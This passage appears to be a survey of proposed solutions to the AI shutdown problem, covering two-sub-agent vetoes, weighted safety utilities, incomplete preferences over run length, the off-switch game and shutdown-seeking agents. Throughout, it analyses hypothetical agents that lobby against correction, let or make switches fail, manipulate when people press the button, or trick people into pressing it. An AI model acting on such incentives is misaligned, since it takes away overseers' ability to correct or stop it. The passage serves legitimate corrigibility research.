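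The agent's incentive to keep the correction is also limited. In another run, a visitor offered the agent extra petrol cars if it replaced its correction with zero. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then began to lobby. With a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to its reward function, it refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. A very large penalty causes other problems, because the agent may devote a lot of resources to protecting its processor from meteorites, or give in to an implausible threat to tamper with it.

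Holtman relies on two other pressures for sub-agents that the deduction misses. A capable agent is often unsure which tasks it will need done later, so it should prefer machines that it can stop and redirect. Society could also make components with built-in stop functions cheaper than those without. Neither pressure ensures that the machines will stop when people ask, rather than just when it suits the agent.

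### Two sub-agents that must agree

John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), divide the agent into two sub-agents. One maximises U_N in a model where an intervention holds the button at "not pressed", and the other maximises U_S in a model where an intervention holds it at "pressed". At each step they must agree on an action, and if either vetoes it, the agent takes a default action.

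The U_N sub-agent plans as though nobody will press the button, and the U_S sub-agent plans as though somebody will. Both will therefore accept an arrangement that gives the U_N sub-agent control if the button is not pressed and the U_S sub-agent control if it is. Neither has a reason to influence the button, and the interventions stop them from choosing actions merely because those actions would be good news about the button. The U_S sub-agent can also veto a plan that would leave the agent unable to stop safely. Both will agree to make copies of the whole agent, but the U_S sub-agent will not agree to a successor that pursues only U_N.

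A commenter on the proposal raised the same question about equipment that applies to the two-sided formula, asking whether the U_S sub-agent would veto removing the button. The reply conceded that it would not, because it assumes a press even if the button is gone. The hope is that the U_N sub-agent won't bother to remove a button that it never expects anybody to press. But the agent might still dismantle the button for another reason, such as needing its copper. The wire from the button to the processor is safer, because each sub-agent thinks an accurate reading will put it in charge and so wants the reading to be accurate.

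The agent can also lose money. Suppose a person presses the button half the time, and somebody sells a ticket for 0.4 that pays 1 if the button's state doesn't match what the person did. The U_N sub-agent expects the button to be up whether or not the person presses it, and the U_S sub-agent expects it to be down either way. Each puts the chance of a mismatch at one half and expects to gain 0.1, so they agree to buy a ticket that never pays. A suggested patch adds a third sub-agent that uses the accurate model and whose only goal is to win bets inside the agent. Nobody in the discussion knew whether this would give the agent a reason to influence the button again.

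Other objections concern the veto. If the default action is to do nothing, it may score so high under U_S that the U_S sub-agent vetoes everything else. One suggested remedy is to add a second do-nothing action that scores slightly higher under U_S than the default, which gives this sub-agent something to bargain for. The sub-agent might also veto long-term investments, since it is sure that a shutdown is coming. The reply was that this depends on U_S, which need not count the short-term losses of investing. Another commenter pointed out that the sub-agents have a reason to destroy each other before the button is pressed, since that would remove the other's veto, and that the proposal simply assumes they won't.

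Wentworth and Lorell want the U_N sub-agent to have most of the bargaining power, so that the agent gets its work done. A commenter doubted that this is possible when each sub-agent has a real veto, because either one can threaten to block everything unless it gets an equal share. The relative scale of U_N and U_S must now be settled by bargaining. If the two sub-agents bargain efficiently, the whole agent should behave like an ordinary maximiser, but the probability of a press that it uses for planning should depend more on their bargaining power than on the evidence. This is very close to planning with a constant weight, except that it uses interventions instead of conditional averages.

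If people can press the button at many different times, the proposal may need a sub-agent for each time. Extending it from shutdown to all the other requests people might make could require many more. If each of 100 sub-agents had an independent 1 percent chance of vetoing a plan, the plan would be blocked 63 percent of the time.

### Putting the switch above the task

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* settles the question of scale by ranking the task last among the agent's five utility functions. Suppose the task utility lies between −1 and 1, and the weights for deference, switch access, truthfulness, caution and the task are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Acting without permission lowers the deference function from 1 to −1, so the agent loses 20 points. It could recover at most 12 points by lying, 5 by causing side effects and 2 by doing the task perfectly, for a total of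 19.

Such an agent takes shutdown into account before every action. It waits for a person, who can let the action go ahead or turn the agent off, and it gets the top score for waiting even if it is sure that the person will turn it off. Supervisors have to do much more work than they would with a button they press only in emergencies. In Nayebi's model they also can't refuse one action and let the agent try another, because a refusal shuts the agent down for good.

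Whether the agent looks after its switch depends on the version of the paper. The 2026 version takes doing nothing as its point of comparison, while the 2025 version takes the present state of the switch. If the agent is certain about the state of the switch, the scores for switch access are:

| Situation | Agent's choice | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switch works | Disable it | −1 | −1 |
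| The switch is about to fail | Prevent the failure | **0** | −1 |
| The switch is about to fail | Let it fail | −1 | **0** |
| The switch is broken | Repair it | −1 | −1 |
| The switch is broken | Leave it broken | **0** | **0** |

The 2025 agent will do maintenance but no repairs, and the 2026 agent will do neither. A designer could penalise only reductions in the chance that the switch works. The agent would then repair the switch if another of its functions gave it a reason to.

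Nayebi's guarantee for longer runs also has conditions that few useful agents could meet. The theorem requires the safety margins to exceed a threshold that rises with the weight the agent gives to future rewards. Given the order of the weights, this is possible only if the agent values a reward at the next step at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Even then, the bound on the chance of a violation grows very fast as the run gets longer. If each step counts a tenth as much as the one before, the bound for a ten-step run multiplies the effect of any error in the learned functions by more than a billion. A real agent might do far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't yet support giving such an agent a long project.

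### No preference about how long to run

The agents in Thornley's theorems interfere with the shutdown button because they prefer carrying on to being stopped, or the reverse. He proposes removing that preference by training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths.

Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two identical banknotes will take whichever comes with an extra penny, but an extra penny of salary won't decide between law and music for someone who has no preference between those careers. An agent with this kind of gap in its preferences can prefer a more profitable long run to a less profitable one without ranking either against a short run.

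Suppose the agent can give up 1 unit of work to make an early shutdown less likely. This makes both short and long runs worse by 1. All the agent gains is a better chance of a long run, which it doesn't count as an improvement, so it refuses. In a later version of the proposal, the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how its actions change the probability of each run length. This resembles planning with a constant chance of shutdown, with a separate weight for each moment the run could end.

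The agent does consider being stopped, since it compares short runs with one another. It will close the valve if its preferences cover the flood that would follow a stop. But repairing a broken button takes a little work in runs of every length and improves none of them, so the agent has no reason to repair it unless the designers make a working button part of its goals.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* objects that incomplete preferences may still lead the agent to manipulate its button. Suppose good days and bad days are equally common, and people press the button on half of each. A long run is worth 10 on a good day and 0 on a bad one, and a short run is worth 1 on any day. Now suppose the agent can arrange for people to press the button on every bad day and no good day. The button is still pressed half the time, so the proportion of short and long runs hasn't changed. But the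 average value of a long run has risen from 5 to 10, and a short run is still worth 1. An agent that compares only runs of the same length will prefer this arrangement.

This again gives the agent an incentive to manage the news, because it can influence which cases end in a long run. Setting the length of the run by intervention would remove this incentive but bring back the false model of people.

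Clark argues that any sufficiently capable agent with a settled goal has a reason to weaken people's power to override it, unless its preferences are incomplete. He notes that Thornley's proposal rejects the argument's premise that one scale can rank all outcomes, but does not dispute the inference. The proposal depends on whether training can produce incomplete preferences and whether they survive as the agent becomes more capable.

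### Agents with a reason to be stopped

Two other designs give shutdown a value of its own. One is the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The agent is unsure what its goal should be, and it can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose its action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −12 to the person. Acting at once is worth −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 5, because the person allows the action only when it is good. The more confident the agent is that its action is good, the more accurate the person must be for the agent to wait, so the design protects the switch least when the agent is confidently wrong. For example, an agent that is 95 percent sure its action is good will wait only for somebody who is right more than 94 percent of the time.

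Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends an agent whose final goal is to be shut down. If it escapes people's control, it presses its own button, so the shutdown acts as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. Such an agent has a reason to keep the button working, but also a reason to frighten or trick people into pressing it. Soares and colleagues raised this objection in 2015, and Goldstein argues that the problem is less serious than it looks. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out another problem, which is that an agent that can shut itself down will do so before it has done any work. Its owners could keep the button out of its reach and promise to press it when the job is finished, but then they have to guard the button from an agent that is trying to press it.
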